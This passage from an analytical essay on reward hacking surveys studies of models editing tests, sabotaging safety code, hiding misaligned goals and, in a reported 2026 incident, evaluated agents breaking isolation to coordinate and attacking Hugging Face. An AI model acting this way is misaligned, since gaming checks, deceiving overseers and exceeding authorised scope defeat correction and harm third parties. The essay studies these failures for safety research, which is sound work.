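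Wang and colleagues also turned their findings into a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers. One of its simplest tests is to run an agent that gives empty answers. Any task on which the agent scores above zero has flawed scoring.

### Repairing the reward from comparisons

SocioHack's patches added rules around a fixed score, whereas preference-based reward repair, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, changes the score itself by adding a correction, g, to the original reward. Each round, the method compares the current policy's runs with those of a reference policy (such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations), then refits g to all the comparisons so far.

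Knowing that a reward function ranks two runs wrongly isn't enough to determine how to fix it. Suppose the original reward gives an exploitative run 10 points and an honest run 6, but a person prefers the honest one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the honest run must score 2 points higher than the exploitative one for this choice to have a probability of 88 percent. The difference between the scores must therefore change by 6 points, which could come from raising the honest run's score, lowering the exploitative run's score, or both.

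To favour lowering the exploitative run, the method chooses g to minimise

prediction error + λ₁A + λ₂B,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of two penalties. A is the average of g(better run)² + g(worse run)² over pairs that the original reward ranked correctly, so it discourages changes where the reward was already right. B is the average of g(better run)² over pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly. In the example, raising the honest run by 6 would add 36 to that pair's contribution to B, while lowering the exploitative run by 6 would add nothing.

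Sometimes the original reward undervalues good behaviour instead, so λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over successive rounds and the comparisons can eventually outweigh this preference. Removing both penalties made performance worse and less stable. The repaired reward began to overvalue mediocre actions because the reference policy took them.

The experiments used four simulations in which optimising the original reward goes badly wrong. In the traffic simulation, for instance, self-driving cars keep the average speed high by blocking a slip road so that other vehicles can't join the motorway. In a small gardening game, the agent visits a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered.

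After two corrections, reward repair outperformed every competing method in three of the simulations. In the traffic simulation, it matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. Some competing methods caught up when given more comparisons, but their performance often rose and fell as they received more data. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have trouble deciding when to stop such a method. Reward repair also matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy started out random, which suggests that the reference mainly needs to provide a useful contrast.

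These results come from only three training runs per method. The comparisons were also simulated from the true reward, with some random errors, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people misunderstand what they are watching.

Besides its guarantee about policies that stop changing, the paper gives an upper limit on regret for a version of the method. Regret is the total amount by which the policies fall short of the best possible one over all rounds. After T rounds, it is at most roughly proportional to √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the limit on the total shortfall and halves the limit on the average shortfall per round.

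The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features. It also requires that, when comparisons with the reference policy would reveal too little, the method instead compares the two policies whose difference is most uncertain. Finding such a pair is impractical in complex environments, so the researchers tested a version that compares the current policy only with the reference policy and isn't covered by the regret guarantee.

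### Penalising detected hacks

*Countdown-Code* examined a simpler patch, which reduces the reward whenever a detector finds a hack. A model must combine several given numbers to reach a target. One file holds the problem and a space for the answer, another holds the test, and the model can edit both. It can therefore solve the problem, replace it with an easier one or disable the test. The researchers can check the arithmetic exactly, so they always know the true reward.

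Only two of the eight models the researchers first tested learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. About 1.2 percent of those solutions contained cheating, which was enough to make several models cheat later. One model with 7 billion parameters ended up cheating on 96 percent of problems.

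The researchers tried their patches on that model. The penalised reward was 1 for a real solution, 1 − p for a hack that passed the test and 0 for a failure, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought the hacking rate below 20 percent, and larger ones worked better. The model also regained its ability to solve the problems without hacking.

Hacks still earned some reward under these penalties. With p = 0.25, a hack earned 0.75, so an honest attempt had a higher expected reward only if it succeeded more than 75 percent of the time. With p = 0.75, the threshold was 25 percent. A penalty of this kind works better when the model can do the task.

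Telling the model not to edit the tests suppressed cheating even faster, but made it worse at solving problems honestly. The share of problems it solved fell to zero with the stricter instructions and settled near 40 percent with the milder ones. A developer who monitored only the hacking rate would have chosen these instructions and missed the drop in solved problems.

The most successful patch was to remove the cheating examples before the initial training. Hacking then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 percent of the problems. This patch required an exact check of every example, but only once, whereas the penalty needed a detector throughout training. A simple detector was enough in this environment because a model can't pass the test with a wrong answer unless it alters the problem or the test. Comparing the files before and after therefore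 catches every hack, including kinds nobody anticipated. Few real tasks have such a complete detector, and the researchers tested the remedies on only one model.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found that a model can return to cheating when honest work earns too little reward. They gave two small language models difficult programming problems and permission to change the tests. At first, the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own code failed. The models then tried to solve the problems properly but rarely succeeded. They went back to rewriting the tests, this time removing any real check.

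When the problems were easier, one of the two models kept solving them and never returned to cheating. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. The first kind of hack failed because the models did it badly, not because anyone had patched it. But a patch that makes a hack fail puts a model in much the same position, and if the task is too hard to solve honestly, the patch may only delay the next hack.

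### Mathematicians closing loopholes by hand

People also patch objectives themselves when they use AI for research. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeatedly changing them and keeping those that score well. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. For each, they supplied a problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function that scored the results.

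AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but reward hacking was still a frequent problem. One user reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length. Before each experiment began, an AI critic checked it for known kinds of hack. This caught common mistakes, but others still appeared during the search. One mathematician said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes".

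Users seldom expected to get the objective right on the first try. They typically ran short experiments and revised the objective based on the results before committing to a run of several days.

Some of these changes were meant to help the search rather than to stop a hack. In one geometry problem, near misses earned no credit, so the score didn't show whether the system was getting closer. The user and a member of the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit while heavily penalising incomplete solutions. The user pointed out that a 99 percent complete solution may look very different from a complete one. Partial credit can make the search easier, but it can also reward progress in the wrong direction.

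The participants published several papers on their discoveries, so this kind of patching worked well enough to be useful. But unlike many designers, mathematicians can often check a final result independently, and their failed experiments mostly waste computing time.

### Why some loops settled

These experiments used different standards for deciding whether the patching loop had settled. BenchJack counted a benchmark as fully patched when its attacker found no exploit, while SocioHack counted new loopholes over 100 rounds. By BenchJack's standard, the four SocioHack systems with a final pass rate of zero might also have looked fully patched. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from when the researchers stopped and what they counted.

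Separating the agent from the evaluator blocks a whole class of hacks at once, as Reflection AI's separate test environment did, and this seems to explain much of the difference between benchmarks. But AlphaEvolve's users still encountered reward hacks even though the evaluation function was protected, because a program could exploit flaws in what that function measured.

The number of possible actions also matters, but the number of ways an action can affect the score is probably a more useful measure. In SocioHack, a plan could be almost anything a person might write about a set of regulations, and each patch ruled out only a small part of that. Countdown-Code's models had two files to edit, and one comparison covered both. However, agents on WebArena and OSWorld also have an enormous number of possible actions, and patching reached zero on both. A designer can limit the ways to affect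 the score with a fixed answer format and strict scoring rules, even when the agent has a lot of freedom.

A patch is also more likely to last if it removes the reason for the exploit. Taking the cheating examples out of Countdown-Code's training data did this, because the model never learned the habit that reinforcement learning would have strengthened. Reward repair can also do this if the correction it learns from one exploit lowers the reward for similar ones. SocioHack's rules left the score unchanged, so any plan that got around their wording could earn the same points in the same way.

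None of these experiments varied the three factors separately, so their relative importance is uncertain. Researchers could test this directly by keeping SocioHack's rule systems and training method but letting the patch-writer change how outcomes are scored instead of adding another prohibition. If new loopholes then became rare, the way the patches were written would largely explain the endless patching in the original experiment. If loopholes kept appearing at the same rate, the more likely cause would be the number of strategies that such open-ended systems allow.

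## Must a reward function be robust everywhere, or only where the policy goes?

After repeated patching, BenchJack stopped finding exploits in two benchmarks, and reward repair beat its reference policy, but these results involve particular opponents and don't show that the repaired scoring would withstand every possible policy. Some researchers think it doesn't have to. Ryan Greenblatt argues that a reward model only needs to be accurate about what the current policy does, as long as people keep correcting it. Alex Turner argues that designers can avoid building systems that look for their evaluators' mistakes.

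### Helpers with weaknesses

Greenblatt was responding to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. The essay distinguishes the main AI system, which acts in the world, from helper systems, such as reward models, that developers use to train or check it. If the main system trains on a helper's scores, it can raise them by exploiting the helper's mistakes.

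The risk depends on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. Gleave considers it high when a policy trains on a learned reward, because training reinforces whatever raises the score the helper gives. The risk is lower when a system only imitates people, because fooling the helper doesn't make the imitation more accurate, but imitation also limits the system to roughly human performance. A tool that only inspects a system after training is also fairly safe, though developers may put some optimisation pressure on it by using its results to decide when to stop a training run or which settings to change.

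In the essay, Gleave expected helpers to be exploitable because he knew of no AI system with a difficult job that had withstood a well-resourced attack. One of the best-defended image classifiers was provably correct on 77.8 percent of pictures when an attacker could alter each one very slightly. This fell to 54.6 percent when the changes could be three times as large, though still invisible to people. That is lower than the 62 percent a classifier from 2012 scored on unaltered pictures.

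Greater ability didn't solve the problem either. KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but researchers used less than 14 percent of KataGo's computing power to train an opponent that beat it in 97 percent of games. They chose Go because they expected programs built to resist an opponent to be unusually hard to exploit.

These attackers deliberately searched for weaknesses. In ordinary training, the only "attacker" may be the learning algorithm, which the essay describes as a relatively stupid optimiser, so the results may exaggerate the danger to a reward model.

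Gleave personally estimated a 20 percent chance of solving this problem before AI transforms society, a 45 percent chance of solving it only afterwards, and a 35 percent chance of never solving it. "Solving" it only means that no practical attack could cause a catastrophe. Because he was pessimistic, he preferred to look for training methods that work even when the helpers have weaknesses, so he wasn't asking for global robustness. Greenblatt replied that ordinary training with fresh human labels is already such a method.

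### Being right about the current policy

In the kind of training Greenblatt defends, a policy trains against a reward model and may start to exploit one of its mistakes. People then label outputs that include the exploit, their labels correct the reward model, and training continues. The corrected model will have other mistakes, but they matter only if the policy finds them before the next correction. Greenblatt therefore thinks poor robustness only means that people have to supply more labels, though he accepts that the people themselves must not be fooled.

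It can be enough for a reward function to be accurate on the outputs the current policy produces. Let an output's error be its proxy reward minus its true reward. When the policy changes, the gain in true reward equals the gain in proxy reward minus the change in average error. If one step changes each output's probability by at most 50 percent of its current value, the average error changes by at most half the average absolute error before the step. So if the average absolute error is 0.02 on the current policy's outputs, any proxy gain above 0.01 means that true reward has also risen. Errors on outputs that the policy never produces can be any size.

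The guarantee weakens quickly without new labels. After ten such steps, an output can be 58 times as likely as at the start, and the average error could have changed by more than 1. If people bring the average size of the errors back to 0.02 before each step, the total loss over ten steps is at most 0.1. This is a simple version of Greenblatt's claim that each human update allows a little more optimisation.

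Rare outputs can contribute much of the average error, yet a small sample will usually miss them. A loophole that earns 100 undeserved points once in 10,000 outputs adds 0.01 to the average error, half of the 0.02 in the example. A sample of 200 outputs would include it only about 2 percent of the time, so people could easily overestimate the reward model's accuracy.

Training makes such a loophole easier to spot by making it more common. Suppose each update multiplies its probability by 1.5. After 10 updates it appears in 0.6 percent of outputs, and 200 labels have a 69 percent chance of including it. After 20 updates it appears in a third of outputs and nobody could miss it. By the 23rd, the policy would be doing little else. People who label 200 outputs every 10 updates will therefore probably catch it early, whereas people who wait for 30 updates will find a policy that has been taken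 over by the exploit. (A single update in real training can have a much larger or smaller effect.)

### How many labels would it take?

Gleave agreed that the policy is the final product, so the reward model's remaining mistakes don't matter once training has produced a good policy. He also agreed that enough rounds of correction would probably produce an accurate reward model. But he thought this could take an enormous number of labels, which might even grow exponentially with the difficulty of the problem.

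Suppose a reward model has 20 weaknesses, such as rewarding false citations or flattering openings, and a policy can exploit any combination of them. If labelling one combination doesn't help correct the others, correcting them all takes about a million labels, and each extra weakness doubles that number. If each label corrects one weakness wherever it appears, 20 labels are enough, and each extra weakness adds one more. Gleave remarked that if the real number were anything like a million, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly.

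He was pessimistic mainly because models remain vulnerable even after adversarial training, though they become harder to attack. He saw no reason to expect the same process to work better as a side effect of training a policy. Greenblatt could reply that those models had to resist any attack, while a reward model only has to withstand one policy at a time.

Greenblatt's own evidence was mostly commercial. Companies were already using human feedback successfully, larger models seemed to need fewer labels, and anyone selling AI had a reason to improve the use of human feedback. The early experiments in which fresh labels kept Atari agents from exploiting an outdated reward model also fit his view.

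Gleave thought these successes might come from relatively easy tasks. A pretrained model has already been trained on many helpful answers, so a small amount of feedback can bring out an ability it has. Making it better than any person at a task would take far more training, and people might not be able to label its behaviour fast enough. He added that collecting labels during training is a nuisance and that developers seem to do as little of it as they can. Another participant doubted that bringing out an existing ability differs so sharply from training a model to surpass people. Predicting what many people will write may require a model to be cleverer than they are, so bringing out its existing abilities could already take it past human level.

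Greenblatt also mentioned a possible way to avoid the problem, direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected that the reward hacking would still happen but be harder to see. He seems to have been right, because later experiments showed the same kind of decline under direct methods.

### Evidence from updating rewards during training

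Aouad and colleagues' formula can put numbers on the disagreement. In the earlier example, 100,000 comparisons limited the gain to 3.9 standard deviations. Raising that limit to 5.9 would take about 1.8 billion comparisons, which looks like Gleave's exponential case.

But all those comparisons cover answers from the starting policy. Suppose people instead collect 100,000 new comparisons after each round of training, and the improved policy's answers vary as much as the original's did. Each round could then add as much as 3.9, so the possible gain would grow in proportion to the number of labels, as Greenblatt would hope. Assuming that much variety is generous, since training usually makes a policy's answers more alike. The formula also describes how labels limit the search for good answers, and removing loopholes may take a different number of labels.

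The 2025 experiments on reward repair partly support both sides. Two rounds of correction worked well, but in the glucose simulation, longer training on the repaired reward eventually worsened performance. The reward had been accurate enough for the policy the researchers checked, but not for the one that further training produced. Greenblatt's view predicts this, and he would respond by collecting more labels. The result also means that a developer can't safely reuse a repaired reward for a longer run without checking it again.

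When labels are scarce, commercial developers may turn to other models. People couldn't have reviewed all of Beam's training attempts, so Reflection AI left much of the checking to models, as Xiaomi did. Models can supply corrections quickly and cheaply, but those models have weaknesses too. Greenblatt's argument assumes that somebody outside the loop, whom the policy can't fool, still checks often enough.

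FAR.AI's more recent work suggests that such helpers also depend on local accuracy. In June 2026 its researchers reported on training in which a lie detector helped oversee language models. Undetected deception became less common as the models grew, and trusted human labellers could be removed, provided that the detector's training data covered the kind of material used to train the model. This is encouraging for on-path robustness, but the condition is a substantial limitation when a policy keeps changing.

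### Can a brief mistake do lasting harm?

Gleave also worried about what a policy learns while its reward model is wrong. He pictured training as a path through many possible programs, some helpful and others harmful. If training rewards only good behaviour, a harmless model may become more capable and stay harmless. But rewarding an exploit strengthens some part of the model that works against its designers. A later correction might remove that part, or it might train it to avoid detection.

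Greenblatt didn't see why exploiting a reward model should have this effect. He expected it to make the policy somewhat less useful, and thought companies would notice early because even fairly weak models can exploit a reward model. He also doubted that occasional training on strange high-scoring outputs would change how a model behaves elsewhere.

*Countdown-Code* is relevant here, although its models first learned to cheat from examples. A small share of bad examples was enough to make cheating a dominant behavior once reinforcement learning rewarded it.

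Penalties greatly reduced the cheating, but removing the bad examples at the start worked better, as Gleave would expect. However, cheating still earned some reward under the penalties, so the cheating that remained may have been a response to that reward rather than a lasting effect of the earlier mistake.

To avoid the risk, Gleave suggested that developers train a policy against the current reward model, have people label its behaviour, and then return the policy to its state before that round. They would correct the reward model and train again, repeating this until people approved of the result. Developers would keep the labels, but the policy wouldn't keep anything it had learned from a mistaken reward. He expected this to take more resources than ordinary training and thought the difference would be a useful measure of how much the reward model's weaknesses matter. Greenblatt asked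 what safety benefit the method would bring beyond better use of labels, since he didn't think temporarily learning an exploit was dangerous.

In a later exchange, Gleave moved closer to Greenblatt's view. He agreed that in the basic case, where people can judge every output, the main drawback of a weak reward model is that it requires more labels. At worst, the policy would keep moving from one exploit to the next and never become useful, which he thought was probably not very dangerous. He also said that lasting harm wasn't central to his view, because he would still be concerned if every policy started afresh after each correction.

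The remaining disagreement was about whether the corrections can keep up, above all on tasks that people can't judge. On those tasks, more labels from a confused person won't fix the reward, and a developer has to rely on AI systems to help judge. Greenblatt thought that his argument extended to AI-assisted judging. Gleave offered one reason it might. An AI helper could learn to answer "I don't know" wherever a person would, and also when an output seemed designed to fool it. Recognising a suspicious output could be easier than judging it correctly, but he noted that researchers were still far from recognising one reliably.

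### Turner's two children

Greenblatt accepts that the policy will find mistakes in its evaluator and relies on people to correct them. In two essays from 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, Alex Turner questioned whether an AI system needs to seek high evaluations at all.

He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She could make him care about doing what she would *rate* as working hard and behaving well, or about actually working hard and behaving well. The two versions of the boy initially act alike. As the first becomes cleverer, he learns how his mother's ratings work. Her crush on his gym teacher makes her rate time spent near the teacher slightly too highly, so he studies less and spends more time in the gym. Eventually he may find a string of meaningless marks that she would rate absurdly highly. The second boy could discover the same flaws,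 but exploiting them wouldn't help him work hard, so he has no reason to do it.

Turner calls the first design grader optimisation. One part of an AI system proposes plans, another grades them, and the first part aims only for a high grade. Even if the grader is an abstract formula inside the system that works exactly as its designer wrote it, a search for the highest grade will tend to find plans that the formula grades too highly. Turner's concern here is separate from the risk of an AI breaking into the grader's computer to change the result.

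This is a form of the optimiser's curse: the option with the highest estimate is likely to be overestimated. Suppose all plans are equally good and the errors in their grades are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-graded of three plans is overrated by 0.85 on average, the highest of a thousand by 3.2 and the highest of a million by 4.9. With heavy-tailed errors, the overrating would grow much faster. Turner accepts that nobody can avoid the curse completely, but he thinks it is mild for someone choosing between a few sensible plans and extreme for a system that searches every plan it could carry out.

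### Making diamonds

His main example is an AI that is supposed to make as many diamonds as possible. Its designer might have a group of very capable people spend 5,000 years judging each plan. Some plan would probably confuse or impair the judges and lead them to give it a huge score. The designer might instead have a program count the diamonds that a model of the world predicts will exist in 100 years under each plan. The search would then favour plans about which the model is badly wrong, or plans that produce objects the program mistakes for diamonds.

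Turner thinks better graders won't solve this, even for simple goals. If a superintelligent system is searching all possible plans for the highest grade, he finds it as hard to imagine a safe grader for planting flowers or moving a single strawberry as one for human values. He therefore doubts that the complexity of human values is the source of the trouble. He also doubts that quantilisers would help much, because the designer would have to know that enough of the plans in the base distribution really make diamonds.

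Turner's alternative starts from the view that reward is an event in training that strengthens whatever tendencies led to it, rather than something the trained system wants. Someone who likes sweets has thousands of small habits, built up over years of eating them, that affect what they do when they see a sweet, feel hungry or walk past a shop. They don't carry a formula for ranking every possible future by its sweets, and removing one habit would hardly matter because the others would remain. Turner calls these influences on decisions "values", and he argues that they don't have to be robust because nothing in the person is trying to maximise their output.

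To build the diamond-maker, he would therefore take a pretrained model and reward it when it collects diamonds. If training went well, the model would learn to base its decisions on diamonds. The reward function would only need to be correct for what happened during training. Even if it would give the highest score to a photograph of a diamond, that flaw would do no harm if the model never produced a photograph during training.

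The trained system would also avoid fooling itself, because it could think about its own thinking. For example, a plan might begin with imagining, in detail, a superintelligence skilled at persuading others that its plans produce diamonds. A system that cares about diamonds can predict that this exercise would leave it deceived and with few diamonds, so it works on better manufacturing methods instead. A system that cares about the grade has an incentive to go through with the exercise.

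Turner's own sketch of such a planner is closer to grader optimisation than this suggests. The planner starts with an empty plan, considers five changes, keeps the first that increases the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats until no change helps. If it runs for long enough, it also selects for plans whose predicted number of diamonds is too high. Its safety must come from which plans it considers and from its ability to recognise the dangerous ones. Turner says the sketch leaves a lot out.

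### Do imperfect values fail in the same way?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that a capable system's plans are strongly selected however it thinks. If they are selected for something slightly different from what the designer wanted, the result can be bad, whether because of a flawed grader or a flawed value. The mother might succeed in giving her son a value of his own but get it slightly wrong. He might care about doing difficult work, for example, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his marks get worse.

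The diamond-maker has the same weakness. During training, somebody might mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one and reward the model for it. The model could then learn to value pictures of diamonds. Or the rewards might strengthen a preference for pretty, transparent rocks. That preference would lead the system to make diamonds in training but later to fill the universe with quartz.

Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. A person can love their mother without having exactly the correct version of that love, and dropping one rule from a diamond-maker's many habits won't stop it making diamonds. Shah agreed about small omissions. His concern was with values that aim at the wrong thing, since these direct all the system's planning ability towards it. I find no conflict between the two points, because

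 one concerns missing pieces of a value and the other concerns wrong ones. The photograph was harmless as long as it never came up in training, but it becomes a serious problem if it earns a reward even a few times. Turner's approach therefore needs the same thing as Greenblatt's, a reward that is accurate on the policy's actual behaviour. Gleave's doubt about whether current reward models achieve even that applies to both.

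Turner also objected that Shah was comparing the two designs unfairly. The designer of a grader optimiser has to get the grader right and then make the system pursue high grades, and even if both steps succeed, the system pursues grades rather than diamonds. Giving a system the right value takes only one step. One participant described this as two gaps instead of one. Shah replied that the size of the gaps matters more than their number, and that whatever lets a designer check a system's values well enough to instil them would also make a good grader. Someone else pointed out an advantage of building a system that seeks a person's approval, which is that the designer doesn't have to decide in advance what it should value.

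Shah also doubted that caring about the right thing removes the incentive to exploit mistakes. Suppose the diamond-maker finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities in the stones. It runs so many factories that a saving of 0.001 percent is worth a great deal, so it examines its concept of a diamond to decide whether the impure stones count. Its search for efficiency now has it probing borderline cases of that concept, much as a grader optimiser probes borderline cases of a grade. Turner's argument about avoiding self-deception doesn't obviously help, because the system isn't being deceived; its training never settled whether such stones are diamonds.

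### Evaluators that change

In most of Turner's examples, the grader stays the same while a much more capable system searches for its flaws. A designer who plans to improve the grader along with the system could accept all the examples and still reject the conclusion. Judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, so perhaps the grader could stay ahead of the system.

Turner considered this and wasn't convinced. Judging is easier when the plan's author is trying to make a good plan, but not when the author knows how the judge works and wants only a high grade. He suspects that a person couldn't reliably judge plans from someone equally clever who had that motive, and he sees no reason to expect the judge to do better as both become more intelligent.

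This argument is persuasive about a single search by a very capable system, which could find and act on a flaw before anyone updated the grader. It is less persuasive about training, where a policy changes in many small steps and people can correct the grader between them. Turner accepts graders in training, and approves of using one to teach a system to care about diamonds. Shah expects most systems in the near future to have goals of their own rather than simply seek high grades, and he thinks better methods of evaluation are useful for giving them the right goals. Their practical advice is therefore more similar than their arguments suggest, though Turner thinks researchers who focus on graders that nobody can exploit will waste much of their effort.

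### Telling the views apart

Counting labels could largely settle the dispute between Greenblatt and Gleave. Researchers could train policies of several sizes on tasks that the starting models can't do, and measure how many new human labels are needed to keep the true reward rising. If the number grows roughly in proportion to the improvement, and larger models need fewer labels, Greenblatt is right about how much labelling is needed. If the number multiplies with each further improvement, Gleave is right. Some of the tasks should be ones that people can judge only with help, and researchers should have a separate, exact way to check the results so that they can tell when the help has failed.

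Gleave's method of returning a policy to an earlier state could directly test whether learning an exploit does lasting harm. One copy of a policy would learn the exploit and then train on the corrected reward, while the other would restart from before the exploit and train only on the corrected reward. Both would then face new tasks where a similar exploit is possible and nobody appears to be checking. If they behave the same, learning the exploit probably did little lasting harm.

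The important test of Turner's argument is whether a policy exploits a flaw in its evaluator that it never encountered in training. Researchers could keep such a flaw hidden during training, then tell the policy about it. The policy should exploit the flaw if it values high scores, but not if it values the task. Researchers could also reward the wrong outcome, such as a picture of a diamond instead of a diamond, in 0.1, 1 or 10 percent of cases, to see whether a slightly wrong reward makes the policy's values slightly wrong or completely wrong.

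Existing results only hint at the answers. Most of the models first tested in *Countdown-Code* didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, although cheating would have earned them more reward. This fits Turner's claim that reward strengthens what a policy already does and isn't something it automatically seeks, but those models may not have come across the hack. In Gray Swan's security exercise, Beam left its authorised scope only when it couldn't finish the task within the rules. It would never have left if it firmly valued the rules, but if it cared only about its score, it might also have left when it could finish within them.

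## What if a failure is hidden or cannot be undone?

Greenblatt's defence of patching assumes that people will label an exploit soon after a policy finds it. To do that, they have to notice the exploit, understand it well enough to correct the reward, and still be able to make the correction. Several researchers think the most dangerous failures won't meet these conditions.

### Failures that nobody sees

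Engineers usually make a technology work by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if this process works for AI, people will probably survive. He concludes that anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe should focus on how the process can fail.

In Wentworth's simplest example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers can fix the faults, or they can let the program fail without reporting them. The dashboard improves either way, and over time more problems go undetected. He thinks training on human ratings has the same effect, because it favours whatever looks good to the raters, including mistakes that people systematically overlook. This can happen even when the model is not trying to deceive anyone and is not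 very capable.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers in every 1,000, and raters recognise 80 of them but believe the other 20. Training against the ratings could remove all 80, and the raters would then see no errors to correct. If a convincing wrong answer scores better than an admission of ignorance, more training could raise the number of wrong answers from 20 to 50 while the measured error rate stayed at zero.

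Developers can guard against hidden failures by keeping some checks out of training, such as an expensive audit of a random sample of answers. The audit becomes less useful if they keep adjusting the training until the audit finds nothing, because this selects for errors that it misses.

Other problems stay hidden because nobody thinks to look for them. Wentworth imagines asking an AI system for a cheap fusion generator that people can build at home. The generator works as requested, but nobody asks whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people in ways that no laboratory test of an engine would have found and that appeared only after decades of widespread use.

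An AI adviser could suggest the missing question, but its users would have to judge the advice. A medieval lord who has never heard of gunpowder can't easily tell whether an adviser is right to say that a strange powder will explode. He could test the claim, but only by following instructions he doesn't understand from a source he has no reason to trust.

These examples show that iteration can fail, but how well it works depends on how quickly a field provides feedback and how many attempts it allows. Researchers can sometimes improve both. For instance, they can plant a known fault in a model and see whether their checks find it. Work on visible problems may also matter more than Wentworth suggests, since people don't always fix the problems they see.

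### Failures that leave no second attempt

Yudkowsky's argument applies even to obvious failures, if people see them too late. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he claims that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He thinks people would eventually learn which ideas work and solve the problem if they had unlimited retries, but a failure at this level would leave nobody to try again.

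In his view, tests on weaker systems can't fully replace those retries, because some problems appear only at dangerous levels of capability. A weak system with bad goals may have no chance of escaping human control, and if it can tell that an attempt would fail, it may behave exactly as a system with good goals would.

Paul Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021) describes a much more forgiving situation. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

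Suppose a translation system makes 10,000 decisions between retrainings, and the worst possible decision costs 10 pence. Even if every decision is wrong, a new kind of failure can cost at most £1,000 before retraining corrects it. If 50 new kinds of failure appear in a year, one at a time, and retraining removes each for good, they cost at most £50,000 in total. On-path robustness is therefore enough in a low-stakes setting.

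The calculation no longer holds if one decision can do unlimited damage, or if the system can prevent its own retraining. Christiano therefore divided the alignment problem in two. Developers could look for a good reward in low-stakes settings and treat preventing a single disastrous act as a separate problem.

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that the first critical attempt has to succeed, but argued that developers can learn from experiments and failures before it. They can create small versions of the expected problems and find out which remedies work. He worried that nothing forces developers to solve the problem before they build a more powerful system, and that they have no clear way to tell which small failures resemble the large one.

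The case for learning from weaker systems is strongest when the cause of a failure will still be present in more capable ones. If a verifier accepts altered tests, a more capable model will probably exploit that too, so developers benefit from finding the flaw early. The case is weakest for a system that behaves well only until it has a real chance to escape. Researchers can offer it a fake chance, but a sufficiently capable system might recognise that it is fake.

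### Can retraining remove what a loophole taught?

The low-stakes argument also assumes that retraining removes a failure once people have found it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a case where this was only partly true. They told a pretrained language model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either by training it on invented documents that described the tricks or by mentioning them in its instructions. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because the tricks worked on them. One trick was to make the program exit early with a code that the test system treated as success.

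The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. Its behaviour also became worse in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims to hide its own. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning was deceptive in this way. When the researchers had it work on code for AI safety research, including the code for their own paper, it attempted sabotage 12 percent of the time. A plausible explanation is that cheating appears alongside other bad behaviour in the pretraining text, so rewarding cheating strengthens the rest.

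The model then received standard safety training based on human preferences about chat-style conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved on agent tasks. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have thought the problem solved, so the attempted repair hid the failure, as Wentworth feared.

Three remedies did work. The first was to prevent the cheating, and the second was to include a wider variety of situations in the safety training. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model then cheated in more than 99 percent of attempts, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent.

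Inoculation prompting is unusual because a prompt that gives general permission to cheat can cover loopholes that nobody has found yet. It limits the wider harm of an exploit but doesn't remove the exploit, so developers still have to stop the cheating.

These results support Gleave's concern that a temporary flaw in the reward can have lasting effects, though the success of broader safety training suggests that the effects needn't be permanent. The experiment shows that cheating can spread to other behaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks on which the tricks worked.

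### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software, so it had switched off some of its usual safeguards. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, each agent was told to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. An agent passed if its flag was correct. OpenAI didn't use the scores for training, but the models had already gone through reinforcement learning on other tasks.

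According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Some tasks have a weakness that can't be exploited in the way the task requires. Agents from different runs were supposed to work in isolation, but they began exchanging messages through a shared service that supplied software packages. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed there.

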